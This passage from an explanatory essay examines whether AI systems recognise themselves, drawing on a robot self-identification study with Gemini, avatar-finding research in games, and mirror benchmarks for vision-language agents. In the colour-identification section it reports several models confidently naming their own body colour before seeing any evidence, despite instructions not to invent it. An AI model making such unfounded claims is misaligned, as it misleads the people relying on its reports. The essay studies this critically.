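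The prompt asked Gemini to determine its identity, its size, how it moved and what surrounded it. To avoid giving the answer away, the researchers called the sensors "sources of information" and the laser scanner "proximity to obstacles", but the description of the "entity" field still gave "a robot, a car or a human being" as examples of possible answers. The prompt illustrated the answer format with an implausible example, a blue flying whale, to test abstraction and whether Gemini kept to the format. Gemini had to guess and could not answer "unknown".

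The robot explored a laboratory for three and a half minutes, which produced 657 observations. That is about three per second, but the stated sampling rate of one per second would give 210. The paper does not explain the difference.

Gemini first described itself as a "static sensing unit". It soon changed this to a mobile robot, and by observation 559 it was describing itself as an indoor robot that navigated by itself and used proximity sensors to avoid obstacles. It never identified the robot's model, the Mecabot Pro.

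A second instance of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the answers from 0 to 5. *Embodied Artificial Cognition* (Dellibarda Varela, 2025) reproduces the full scoring instructions, which identified the robot as a Mecabot Pro. For identity, "I am a robot" earns 3, a mobile robot with relevant details earns 4, and only an answer that names the Mecabot Pro earns 5. The average of 3.27 therefore means that a typical answer was slightly better than "I am a robot". The judge could also be harsh, giving "static sensing unit" 0 although the instructions award 2 for "a complex machine".

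The researchers then repeated the test with one kind of input missing each time:

| Input removed | Identity | Movement | Size | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 3.37 | 3.14 | 2.59 |
| Summary of earlier answers | 2.04 | 2.86 | 3.61 | 2.50 |
| Camera | 1.66 | 3.04 | 3.59 | – |
| Position, orientation and speed | 3.78 | 3.19 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| Acceleration | 3.59 | 2.93 | 3.99 | 2.56 |
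| Distance to obstacles | 2.84 | 2.78 | 3.96 | 2.64 |

Without the camera, Gemini often identified itself as an inspection drone holding a fixed position. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that it needed a view of the floor to infer that it was not flying. Without the summary, its answers lost continuity, and the scores jumped between 0 and 5.

### The case for a minimal self

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues infer a minimal self from these results. In philosophy, this usually means the bare sense of being the one who is perceiving and acting now, without a life story or a detailed self-image. They argue that Gemini distinguished the robot from its surroundings, maintained that identity over time, and lost it when they removed vision or memory. Nobody had told Gemini that it was a robot, so it had to combine present sensations with its record of the past. They conclude that such systems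 can build "structured, temporally grounded models of their own identity".

The table supports part of this, since vision and memory clearly mattered for identity. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also write that the full set of inputs outperformed every reduced set, but in their results it came first only for movement. Removing position, orientation and speed, the nearest thing this robot has to proprioception, raised the identity score from 3.27 to 3.78. If a sense of self grew out of bodily sensation, one would expect the score to fall.

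The size estimates are also poor. On average, Gemini estimated the robot's length at 240 mm, when it is really 541 mm, and overestimated its height by half. The study did not test whether Gemini could predict what would happen if the robot moved in a new way, so it gives no evidence of a self-model as defined here. The "predictive awareness" the paper reports is the refinement of a description using earlier ones.

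The researchers used a structural equation model, which estimates the strength of each influence in a diagram of how variables affect one another, to find out how the parts of this awareness depend on each other. They concluded that the system must establish what it is before it can interpret its movement. But each answer fed into the next, so the 657 answers are far from independent, and tests that assume independence will make weak effects look more certain than they are.

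A more basic difficulty is that a separate navigation program, not Gemini, steered the robot. Dellibarda Varela also ran a version in which a person steered, obtained similar scores, and took this as a sign that the findings were robust. But in both versions, nothing Gemini did changed what it sensed. TIAGo could wave its hand and check whether the image followed, whereas Gemini could take no action to test whether the robot was its own.

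### Recognising oneself or classifying a device

Suppose a clerk in an office receives the same readings and photographs and is told to work out "your" identity. The clerk would soon write, "I am a small wheeled robot that moves around indoors," which is true of the robot but not of the clerk. To write this, the clerk has to know what sort of machine takes photographs from near the floor and rolls around benches, and has to follow the instruction to write "I".

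Gemini's task had the same form. The prompt had already established that the data were about "you", which is the linking premise that Bringsjord's robot received as line 3. Gemini 2.0 Flash then only had to classify a device from labelled measurements, and it did that fairly well. A newer model might name the Mecabot Pro at once and score 5, but it would still get the "I" from the prompt.

The clerk already has a body, whereas the robot is the only candidate for Gemini's. That makes the researchers' choice of words reasonable, but it doesn't make the identification Gemini's achievement. If someone switched the data to a drone's halfway through, Gemini would presumably begin to describe itself as a drone, and that description would be as right or wrong as the first.

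Two changes to the experiment would help separate the possibilities. The researchers could ask "What device produced these data?" instead of "What are you?" If the answers were equally good, the first-person wording would have added nothing. They could also give the model control of one robot, show it data from two, and ask which was its own. The model would then have to find the linking premise itself, by acting and comparing the results. Even then, its choice of robot would be better evidence than its self-description, because some agents at mirrors have described themselves falsely.

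### The serial number

A programmer could give a warehouse robot with the number 4471 on its chest one instruction, to print "that is me" whenever its camera detects that number. If the program can read reversed digits, the robot will be right every time it is in front of a mirror.

Now the programmer copies the instruction to robot 4472. When 4472 sees 4471 across the aisle, it wrongly prints "that is me". The same program was right on the first robot only because the programmer had installed it on robot 4471, and nothing in the program detects which machine it is running on.

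A better version compares the serial number in the camera image with the one stored in the machine's own memory. This program can be copied to any robot in the warehouse and still give the right answer. It relates the image to the machine running it, if only through one number, which is more than Gemini had to do. It is still far from a self-model, since it would work equally well on a forklift or a camera on a pole.

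It also matters whether "that is me" affects what the robot does. If the sentence only appears on a screen, the robot could see a box sliding towards 4471 in a security mirror, correctly report that it was itself in danger, and still not move. If the result goes to the program that controls the wheels, the robot can move out of the way. Cogito's line 6 can guide action in this way, because it turns a fact about an image into a reason to wipe a forehead. Gemini's answers went only to the judge and into its own next prompt.

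The better program can still be fooled by swapping the number plates of 4471 and 4472. Suppose a box then slides towards the robot now carrying 4471's plate. The real 4471, watching from a safe spot, sees its own number in the mirror and jumps aside. The robot in the box's path sees a number that isn't its own and stays put. Either robot could have avoided its mistake by first rolling a few centimetres and checking which figure in the mirror moved with it.

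## Finding which figure one controls in a game

A player starting an unfamiliar video game may see several figures on the screen and not know which is their avatar. They can find out by pressing a key and watching which figure moves, much as robot 4471 could have rolled forward and watched the security mirror. The player doesn't need a mirror because they already see the avatar from outside, whereas an agent in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) has to find a reflection to learn the colour of its body.

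A game also removes most other bodily signals. The player can't feel the avatar's joints and gets no double touch when the avatar bumps into something. They have only the commands they gave and the images that followed, so finding the avatar is almost purely contingency tracking.

### People and learning programs

The best-known study of this problem is *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, which Julian De Freitas and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. They built several simple games in which 124 people had to work out which figure they controlled to play effectively. Some versions changed what the keys did or moved control to another figure. People were nearly optimal at finding their avatar. Well-known deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, were far from optimal, although they can master much more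 complex games.

These games are hard for a program that turns each picture directly into an action. If the figures look the same and the avatar changes from round to round, the same picture can call for different moves. The program has to remember what happened after its last command. It also has to make a first move that brings it no closer to the goal, to find out which figure it controls.

The comparison doesn't show that people succeed because they have a sense of self, since they already knew that the player usually controls one figure in a game, whereas the algorithms had to learn this from rewards. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that self-orienting lets people cope flexibly with new settings. The philosopher L. A. Paul proposes in *The computational self*, a talk on collaborative work with such games, that people centre on themselves as physical agents in the real world much as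 they solve "the avatar problem" in a first-person game.

### Four identical squares

Suppose four identical squares stand on an open board. One obeys the player, who can move it up, down, left or right. The others each choose one of these directions at random at every step. The probability that a particular random square matches all of *n* commands is

(1/4)ⁿ

There are three such squares, so the probability that at least one of them still looks like the avatar is higher:

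1 − (1 − (1/4)ⁿ)³

| Commands | One particular square matches them all | At least one of the three does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 58% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 18% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The player can rule out all three random squares in fewer than two commands on average, and four are usually enough. Adding more random squares makes little difference because each command rules out about three quarters of those that remain. With 99 random squares, seven commands leave less than a 1% chance of a false match.

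Now suppose one of the squares copies the avatar one step late. The player presses right three times and then up:

| Command | Avatar | Late copier |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Still |
| Right | Right | Right |
| Right | Right | Right |
| Up | Up | Right |

A player who overlooks the first step and stops after the third can't tell the two squares apart. Someone who checks only whether a square moves when they press a key won't notice the difference at the fourth step either. Random commands expose the copier because each command has only a one in four chance of being the same as the previous one. After the first step, the copier therefore matches the player's commands no more often than a square that moves at random.

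Random commands are not enough to identify the avatar if the player doesn't know how quickly the game responds. Over a slow connection, the real avatar might also move one step late. A player who allows for any short delay will find that both squares match the commands perfectly, one immediately and the other a step later. The square that moves first is the better guess, because a copier cannot move before the thing it copies.

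The player can also drive the earlier square into a wall. If the later square copies its movements, it will stop too, one step afterwards. If it keeps moving in the direction of the command, it is receiving the commands itself and is a second, slower avatar, so the player was wrong to look for only one.

### Comparing what each action would do

A learning program that plays from the screen has to find its avatar among thousands of pixels. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, defined the part of the screen that an agent controls. A pixel belongs to the contingent region if at least two of the available actions would give it different colours in the next picture:

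colour after action *a* ≠ colour after action *b*, for some *a* and *b*

In the road-crossing game *Freeway*, the pixels around the player's chicken meet this condition, but those around the cars do not, because the cars move the same way whatever the player does.

An agent can take only one action at a time, so it never sees what the other actions would have done. But an Atari emulator can save a game's state and restore it. Bellemare and colleagues used this to try different actions from the same moment and mark the pixels that differed, which make up the contingent region. They then trained a simple classifier to predict this region from the colours around each pixel in the current and previous frames. A robot could not collect its training data this way, because it can't return a room to an earlier state.

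They also tested a method that needs no saved games. It learns from ordinary play how likely each pixel is to change colour after each action, and looks for pixels where the choice of action makes a large enough difference. Across 51 games, the first method classified 96.9% of pixels correctly on average and the second 91.9%. These averages overstate how well the methods find the contingent region, because most of the screen usually lies outside it. The first method found only 57% of the contingent pixels and the second 36%. Bellemare and colleagues attribute the first method's low detection rate to predicting in blocks of 5 by 5 pixels, which blurs the edges. The first method still found the region around the avatar in every game that had one.

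The program then estimated the avatar's position by assuming that it moves smoothly, and gave a reinforcement-learning agent both this position and the colours on the screen. Bellemare and colleagues tested this on 46 games they had not used to design the method. With one way of describing the screen, knowing the position significantly improved scores in 17 games and worsened them in 7. With another, it improved scores in 22 games and worsened them in 6.

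The failures show that a contingent region is not always an avatar and can include the player's missiles. In *Asterix*, the agent's actions also affected the icons that show how many lives remain, which disrupted the tracking until the agent was on its last life. In first-person and side-scrolling games, a single command can shift most of the picture. The program can distinguish the avatar from these other things only through its designers' assumption that the avatar is in one place and moves smoothly.

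### Guessing the action from two pictures

In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict which action the agent took between two successive pictures of the game. This is called an inverse model because it reverses a forward model, which predicts the next picture from the action. The network learns from the agent's existing record of its actions, so nobody has to label the avatar.

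Bayes' rule explains why this task leads the network to the avatar:

P(action | change) = P(change | action) × P(action) / P(change)

If a car is equally likely to move in a given way after every action, P(change | action) equals P(change). These terms cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving P(action), so watching the car does not help in guessing which action was taken. Watching the chicken helps because it moves differently after different actions.

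The network divides the picture into a 9 by 9 grid. For each cell, it computes a score for every possible action and an attention weight that sets how much the cell counts. The weights add up to 1. The network multiplies each cell's scores by its weight, adds up the results for each action across all cells, and converts the totals into probabilities.

Suppose *Freeway* has three actions: up, down and stay. The chicken's cell gives the correct action a score of 3 and the others 0, while a car's cell gives all three 0. If all the attention is on the chicken, the probability of the correct action is e³/(e³ + 2), or about 91%. If half the attention is on the car, the score falls to 1.5 and the probability to 69%. If all of it is on the car, each action has a probability of 33%. Training rewards correct predictions, so it shifts attention towards the chicken. These scores are invented, but the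 network combines its cells' scores in this way.

Sometimes no grid cell helps predict the action. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game, commands have no effect in the middle of a jump. Choi and colleagues therefore added a training term that spreads the attention more evenly across the cells when the action can't be predicted. In the four games where they measured the error, the estimated position of the controlled figure was typically one or two grid cells from the true one.

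They used the avatar's position to encourage exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent may have to fetch a key and reach a door before it gets much reward, and random play seldom gets that far. The program therefore gives the agent a bonus of 1/√*N* the *N*th time it is in a given situation. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, so the agent gets a larger bonus for taking its avatar somewhere new.

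The table shows average scores over three runs of A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, after 100 million steps. The last column comes from a control experiment in which the program read the avatar's location from the game's memory.

| Game | A2C alone | With learned location | With true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 7.2 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 13 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
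| *Private Eye* | 574 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 204 | 1,100 |

With PPO, another standard algorithm, the score on *Montezuma's Revenge* rose from 29 to 11,618 after 500 million steps. Choi and colleagues note that another team had scored 1,797 with PPO alone, but the gain is still large by that comparison. Finding the avatar does not account for all of the gain, because the bonus also depended on the avatar's room and the agent's points. Returning to a familiar spot with a newly collected key could therefore earn another bonus.

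The method would have trouble with the four squares. The network calculates its attention weights from the second picture alone, so it learns what the avatar looks like and where it tends to be. Four identical squares on a plain background would get about the same weight, whichever one the agent controlled. The scores also use the change between the pictures, so a program could compare each cell's prediction with the action the agent took and pick the square whose predictions are consistently correct. Choi and colleagues did not use the scores this way, and in the games they chose, the avatar's appearance was usually enough to identify it.

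### Newer models and their false avatars

Researchers still train networks to guess actions, now often as part of a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after an action. Such a model usually compresses each picture into a short list of numbers. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, trained one by minimising

error in predicting the next list + λ × error in guessing the action

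where λ sets the importance of the second part. With the first part alone, the network could cheat by giving every picture the same list. It would then predict the next list perfectly and know nothing about the scene. The second part prevents this, because identical lists give no clue to the action.

Ivashkov and colleagues tested the idea on moving dots. When the actions controlled one dot and another moved at random, the network stored only the controlled dot's position. The random dot's position would not have helped it infer the action and would have made the next list harder to predict. When one command moved two dots together, the network stored the two coordinates of their shared movement. It identified what the agent could control but did not divide it into separate figures.

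In another test, the agent could move a triangle but not control its rotation, which was random. A second network redrew the triangle from the stored numbers as a blurred blob in the right place, as if it had averaged all the possible orientations. When the agent could also turn the triangle, the drawing was sharp.

A network that learns to guess the agent's actions can also pick out something the agent doesn't control. In *Pong*, both paddles follow the ball. Once an agent plays well, its opponent's paddle tends to go up when its own does, so the opponent's movements help the network guess the agent's action. Ivashkov and colleagues warn that their network may keep such features if the agent's behaviour is biased. The late copier can cause a similar error when the player keeps pressing the same key. Random actions prevent the error with the opponent's paddle, for the same reason they help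 in Sun and colleagues' statistical search for a body. Bellemare's first method also avoids it, because it compares different actions from the same moment, when the opponent is in the same situation.

*MInCo* (2025) uses action guessing to keep a network focused on the controllable parts of distracting scenes. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses it to store the controllable and uncontrollable parts separately, which makes the model more robust. *EnvRL* (2026) trains agents to name the action that led from one state to the next. However, the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that many effective world models do not use action guessing.

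### Language models in unfamiliar games

A language model can look for its avatar without any training on the game. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families on 12 games that people had played in an earlier brain-imaging study. The games differ from those of De Freitas and colleagues but include a similar problem as part of a larger one. The models received a text description of the board that gave only each object's colour and position, so no label identified the avatar. In one written trace, a model works out which coloured object it probably controls and then confirms this with a single move.

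The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 11% of the game levels, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65%, and people solved 75%. A conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm solved 28% and needed orders of magnitude more experience. People typically needed 32 steps to win a level again right after winning it. The models' medians ranged from 45 to 88 steps, partly because some models repeated their first winning route, including its detours.

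These results suggest that the slow learning De Freitas and colleagues found is not a general limit on machines. They don't show how good the models are at finding an avatar, since Botos and colleagues scored progress through whole levels. The models also had help from the main experiment's instructions, which described how grid games generally work, and probably from text about many games in their training data.

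*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also removes the instructions, so the agent must play a set of games without being told the objective or what its controls do. According to *Twin* (2026), one strong model scored 7.8% when it played directly and 61.1% when it worked through ready-made coding software. When the software also had it write and test a model of the game in code, it scored 93.3%. The low first score is therefore a poor measure of what the model could work out with better tools.

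Some of these games have no avatar to find. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one in which the agent changes the colours of tiles to satisfy a pattern, and in later levels one control changes several tiles together. The agent has to learn exactly what it controls, but no tile represents the agent.

### Controlling a figure and being it

Suppose Mia has been moving the second of the four squares when the game switches her to the fourth without warning. She presses up, and the fourth square rises while the second stays still. She might say "I control that one now" or "I'm that one now". Players say both, and she would press the same keys either way. A program could handle the switch by replacing a stored 2 with a 4, and that number is equally consistent with both sentences.

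In a game where a soldier flies a drone, the figure a player controls can differ from the one the player identifies with. While the player steers the drone, the soldier stands motionless in a field, and the game ends if an enemy hits him. An agent that protects only the figure it controls will leave the soldier exposed. A human player would probably say "I'm down there in the field" and bring him to shelter first.

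The agent could learn to do the same after losing a few games. It would need to store a second fact, that the game ends if the soldier is hit. Storing that fact would not make the agent the soldier either, just as a chess player is not the king even though they control all 16 of their pieces and lose when the king is checkmated.

Being a figure in a game is partly make-believe, since Mia is on her sofa the whole time. In the journal *Game Studies*, Verran describes players as both being and not being their avatars. Feeling in control of a figure may also differ from feeling that it is part of oneself. In *Positive Narrativity Enhances Sense of Agency toward a VR Avatar* (2025), a positive story about an avatar strengthened people's sense of controlling it, but the groups with positive and negative stories did not differ significantly in how much they felt the avatar was part of themselves.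 The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence, because a study can miss a real one.

The change of squares counts against the idea that the program is its avatar, even though the program, unlike a human player, has no body outside the game. When control moves from the second square to the fourth, the program keeps its memory of the game, its goal and its commands, and it keeps playing while the second square stands idle. This would be hard to explain if the program had been the second square.

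De Freitas and colleagues could reply that this is how a self-representation ought to work. They describe a computational self as a representation of one's body in a particular time and place, together with the recognition of that representation as the agent. On this view, going from 2 to 4 is like noticing that one has moved. The disagreement is then about what "recognition" means. If sending commands to the right square is enough, a very short program has it. If the program must also represent the square as itself, playing well is poor evidence of recognition, because the program can reach the goal by representing only that square 4 responds to the commands.

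Even an agent with much richer reasoning might not need the word "I". Roelofs argues in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* that agents in certain relations to one another could act rationally by thinking only in terms of "we", without knowing which member of the group they are.

A tester could learn more by giving the second square a key just before the change. Mia would remember where the locked door is, since that knowledge is hers, but she would not expect the fourth square to have the key. A program that took the fourth square straight to the door would have confused its own information with its old avatar's possessions. If it went back for the key first, it would have kept the two separate, but it could do that with one list for the game and another for each square.

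## Mirror tests for vision-language agents with simulated bodies

In 2026, two research groups tested whether ready-made vision-language models could use a mirror to learn about a simulated body without being trained on the task. A third group studied whether mirrors confuse robots that are doing other tasks.

### Moving a hand to a mark

*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) stays close to the original mark test. Each simulated scene contains a human or robot body with a mark on it, a mirror in front of the body, and a hand that the model controls. A fixed camera sends the model a picture. The model moves the hand one step in any of six directions, gets a new picture and chooses again. It succeeds if the hand comes within a set distance of the mark on the body in at most ten more steps than the shortest route requires. The hand only slides from place to place, so the model doesn't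 need to know how an arm bends.

The scenes are the same at all four levels of difficulty, but the prompt becomes less helpful:

| Level | What the prompt reveals | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is a mirror, and here is a step-by-step way to reason about it | 0.50 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| 1 | There is a mirror | 0.27 (GPT-4.1) |
| 2 | Nothing about the mirror | 0.00 (every model) |
| 3 | Nothing about the mirror, or about the mark being on the model's own body | 0.03 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

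Guo and colleagues tested 18 models, ranging from small open ones to commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A human player given the same pictures and moves succeeded every time. A program that moved at random succeeded in 1.5% of trials.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.03 at Level 3 is little different from the zeros. The published fractions are consistent with 66 scenes per level, so 0.03 would mean two successes. A random program with a 1.5% success rate would succeed at least twice in 66 scenes about a quarter of the time.

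GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.27 to zero when the prompt stopped mentioning the mirror. The scene had not changed, so the model most likely failed to recognise that it was shown a reflection. People usually recognise a mirror at a glance. A model that doesn't will fail the test before it gets to identifying whose body is reflected.

### Why some models did worse than random

Success rates hide how badly a model missed, so Guo and colleagues also measured how much of the distance to the mark the hand had covered by the end:

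completion = 1 − (final distance − threshold) / (starting distance − threshold)

Suppose the hand starts 45 cm from the mark and counts as touching it at 5 cm. If it ends 25 cm away, the completion is 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. If it ends 85 cm away, the completion is 1 − 80/40, or −1. The random program scored about −0.09, so its hand ended slightly farther from the mark than it began.

When the prompt mentioned the mirror but gave no other guidance, GPT-4.1 scored 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.59. When the prompt didn't mention the mirror, they scored −0.81 and −1.07, and only 27% of Sonnet's moves brought the hand closer to the mark, compared with 49% of random moves. Guessing should do about as well as the random program, so a model that does this much worse must be moving the hand consistently towards the wrong place. Guo and colleagues explain that such a model steers the hand towards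 the body in the mirror. That body appears to stand behind the glass, so each move towards it takes the hand farther from the real one.

This explanation may not cover the weakest models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B at Level 0 and LLaVA-1.5-7B at Levels 1 and 3 have identical scores on every measure, to three decimal places, for both human and robot bodies. Two different models given different prompts are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes by misunderstanding a mirror. They probably repeated a single move regardless of the image, which could also take the hand far from the mark.

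### What the hardest level tests

Guo and colleagues designed Level 3 to capture the central challenge of the mark test. They argue that a model can succeed there only by inferring that the marked body in the mirror is itself. The zeros at Level 3 are weak evidence about whether models can make this inference, because the models had already failed at Level 2, where they knew that the mark was on their own body. Something other than not knowing whose body was marked must have stopped them. Some models even got closer to succeeding at Level 3, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rose from 0.05 to 0.25 and GPT-4.1's from −0.81 to −0.36.

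A model's result at Level 3 also depends on how it interprets the task. If the prompt asks it to move the hand to the mark, and the only visible mark is the one in the mirror, a model that reaches for the mirror has followed the instruction. If the prompt also omits this request, the model has to guess that it should touch the mark. In either case, a model could fail even if it represents itself well. A second mark visible without the mirror, like the one on the gorillas' wrists, would show whether the model had understood the goal.

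A success in *MirrorBench* would be ambiguous too, because the model would not need to think of the marked body as its own. A model that recognised the mirror could work out where the body stood and move the hand to the mark, just as it could if the marked body were a shop dummy in front of the mirror.

### Finding out one's own colour

In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) have a vision-language model control a simulated humanoid. The model cannot directly see the humanoid's colour, which matches one of three cubes in the room. At each step, the model receives the view from the humanoid's eyes, the humanoid's position and orientation, and a note of the previous step. It can walk forwards or backwards, turn 30 degrees, or finish. It chooses a cube by walking up to it and finishing within 100 steps.

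The model is prompted to identify "your own body color using mirror evidence" and then select the matching cube. The prompt therefore reveals that there is a mirror, as the first two levels of *MirrorBench* do, but not where it is.

Ziliotto and colleagues ran eight models for 21 episodes in each of five conditions. An agent that picks a cube at random will be right a third of the time. But an agent that never picks one scores zero, so a score below a third may reflect failure to choose more than wrong choices.

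In the second condition, Ziliotto and colleagues kept the same prompt but removed the mirror, so nothing in the room could reveal the agent's colour. The differences below use unrounded scores.

| Model | With mirror | Without mirror | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
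| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Sonnet scored highest with the mirror, but the scores of Qwen and both Gemma models fell more when the mirror was removed, so their results are stronger evidence of mirror use. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly nine times with the mirror and eight times without it, which is almost no evidence that the reflection helped.

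Sonnet was right in 11 of 21 episodes without a mirror. Luck could reasonably explain this, without any other clue in the room. An agent guessing among three cubes would get 11 or more right about 6% of the time. If all eight agents had guessed, at least one would have done so in more than a third of such experiments.

Comparing Sonnet and Qwen requires care because they behaved differently without a mirror, when they had no evidence to go on. Sonnet chose a cube in every episode. Qwen chose in only nine of the 21, got three right, the number expected from guessing, and let the time run out in the other 12. If we count only the episodes in which the agent chose, Qwen's success rate falls from 0.79 to 0.33 without a mirror, and Sonnet's falls from 0.90 to 0.52. These drops of 0.46 and 0.38 are too close to distinguish with such small samples. Even in the full results, the standard error of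 the difference between the two drops is about 0.18, nearly as large as the difference itself.

However, the prompt told agents to keep exploring if they were uncertain. An agent that keeps exploring without a mirror but chooses when it has one is treating the reflection as evidence. This makes Qwen's record somewhat more convincing than Sonnet's, despite Qwen's lower score. GPT-5.1 was in between, as it explored for an average of 98 of the 100 steps and then chose a cube anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose after only 15 steps.

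### What happened before the choice

Ziliotto and colleagues also recorded whether an agent had seen the mirror before making its choice. Gemma 4 31B had not seen it in 5 of its 12 correct episodes, compared with only 1 of 19 for Sonnet. The agents must have guessed in those episodes, since they had no other way to learn their colour.

Ministral had the mirror in view in 18 of 21 episodes but chose correctly in only two. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute this to a failure to extract the colour from the reflection and use it. Their other measures suggest that Ministral had more trouble walking to a cube and finishing the task than finding out its own colour. It named its true colour at some point in 14 episodes and rarely named any colour before seeing the mirror, but it chose a cube only three times in all.

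Even a perfect score in the basic condition would leave self-recognition in doubt, because an agent can pass by reporting the colour of the only robot it sees. That robot is its reflection, and the prompt has already linked the mirror to the agent's own colour. Gemini received the same kind of help with the wheeled robot's sensor data, because the prompt established that the data were about "you".

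### Claiming a colour without evidence

Every reply had to include an "identification" of the agent, and "unknown" counted as no claim. Ziliotto and colleagues counted an episode as confabulation if the agent named a colour before it had seen the mirror. In the room without a mirror, Sonnet named a colour in all 21 episodes, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19, despite an instruction in the prompt not to invent visual evidence. With a mirror in the room, Sonnet still named a colour too early in 13 episodes.

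The format encouraged these claims, because the prompt required the field to always be present and did not mention that an agent could answer "unknown". But the format didn't force them. Under the same rules, GPT-5.1 made such a claim in only 8 of its 21 episodes without a mirror, and Ministral in 5.

Sonnet also named its true colour at least once in 16 of the 21 episodes without a mirror, but it gave as many as 100 replies per episode. An agent that names the colours of the cubes one after another will soon name the right one. Any measure that gives credit for a single correct statement has the same weakness.

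The wording of a confident "my body is blue" therefore doesn't show whether the agent saw its reflection, copied the colour of a cube or made the colour up. The timing of the answer is more informative. If an agent answers "unknown" until the mirror comes into view and then names the right colour, its answer probably depends on what it saw.

### Being told the wrong colour

The third condition restored the mirror, but the prompt began with a false statement that the agent was a robot of another colour. Sonnet's score dropped from 0.91 to 0.14, or 3 correct choices out of 21, when guessing would have given about 7. Sonnet had the mirror in view in every episode, for 37 steps on average, but named its true colour in only 6 episodes. GPT-5.1 stayed at 0.52, the best score in this condition, and Qwen fell to 0.43.

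Ziliotto and colleagues interpret this as a test of whether an agent trusts what it sees over a false belief. However, the false statement was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. A model may take "you are a red robot" as a role to play and keep to it even when the mirror shows otherwise. Writing the same claim on a wall of the simulated room instead would test this. If Sonnet then believed the mirror, that would show it had been following an instruction rather than distrusting what it saw.

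Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour in 20 of the 21 episodes but chose the matching cube in only 7. It may have wavered between the two colours, or settled on the right one but failed to reach the cube in time.

### Other robots in the room

The fourth condition added one to six moving robots, which the agent could see both directly and in the mirror, so reporting the colour of the only robot in sight would no longer work. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 15 of 21 episodes, and Sonnet and Qwen in 14 each. The other five models were correct in 4 to 8.

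Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in this crowd than in the empty room, where it was right only nine times. It explored for longer in the crowd, averaging 43 steps instead of 24, and had the mirror in view in 20 episodes instead of 16. Some of its failures in the empty room may have come from stopping too early, and some of the improvement may be chance.

Ziliotto and colleagues intended the agents to find the reflection that moved when they did. The successful agents may have done so, but none of the measures records whether an agent made a test movement and watched the result. An easier method was to look for the reflection with no counterpart in the room, since every other robot could appear in both places but the agent's own body appeared only in the mirror. An agent could recognise itself this way without tracking whether the reflection's movements matched its own. It could also pick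 the wrong figure and still choose the right cube, because some robots had the same colour.

The fifth condition placed moving robots and clutter in a mirrored room, so that objects sometimes hid the reflection. Scores were low, at 0.48 for Sonnet, 0.24 for GPT-5.1 and less for the rest. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that self-identification breaks down when the reflection is partly hidden. A simpler explanation is that the agents were told to "Explore the room and observe distractor robots" but were never asked for their own colour. Most ended without naming one. This condition had no cubes to choose, and a random guess among the ten possible colours would be right a tenth of the time. Until someone repeats the test and asks agents for their colour, it measures whether they volunteer it more than whether they can find it out.

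### When a mirror gets in a robot's way

A robot may need to cope with mirrors even when it has no reason to look at itself. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with RoboDojo-Mirror, a benchmark that adds mirrors to ordinary tasks such as stacking blocks, folding clothes and inserting tubes. Despite the title, the robots did not have to learn anything about themselves, and in the main experiments a robot could succeed by ignoring the mirror completely. A similar test for an animal would be to have a chimpanzee reach for a banana beside a mirror.

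The study compared five policies, which are programs that turn camera images into robot movements. Four were robot-control models, and the fifth was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that used the images to determine where the robot should move its grippers. Each policy performed eight simulated tasks in four settings: without mirrors, with one upright mirror, with two, and on a mirrored tabletop.

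| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 46.9 |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% | 40.6 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 50.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 56.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10.8 |

Astra's success rate fell least, but it was tested on only 40 episodes per setting, compared with 120 for the others, and the 95% confidence interval for its drop runs from 1.7 to 20 points. The policies also had different time limits, so the table is more useful for seeing how each one reacts to mirrors than for ranking them.

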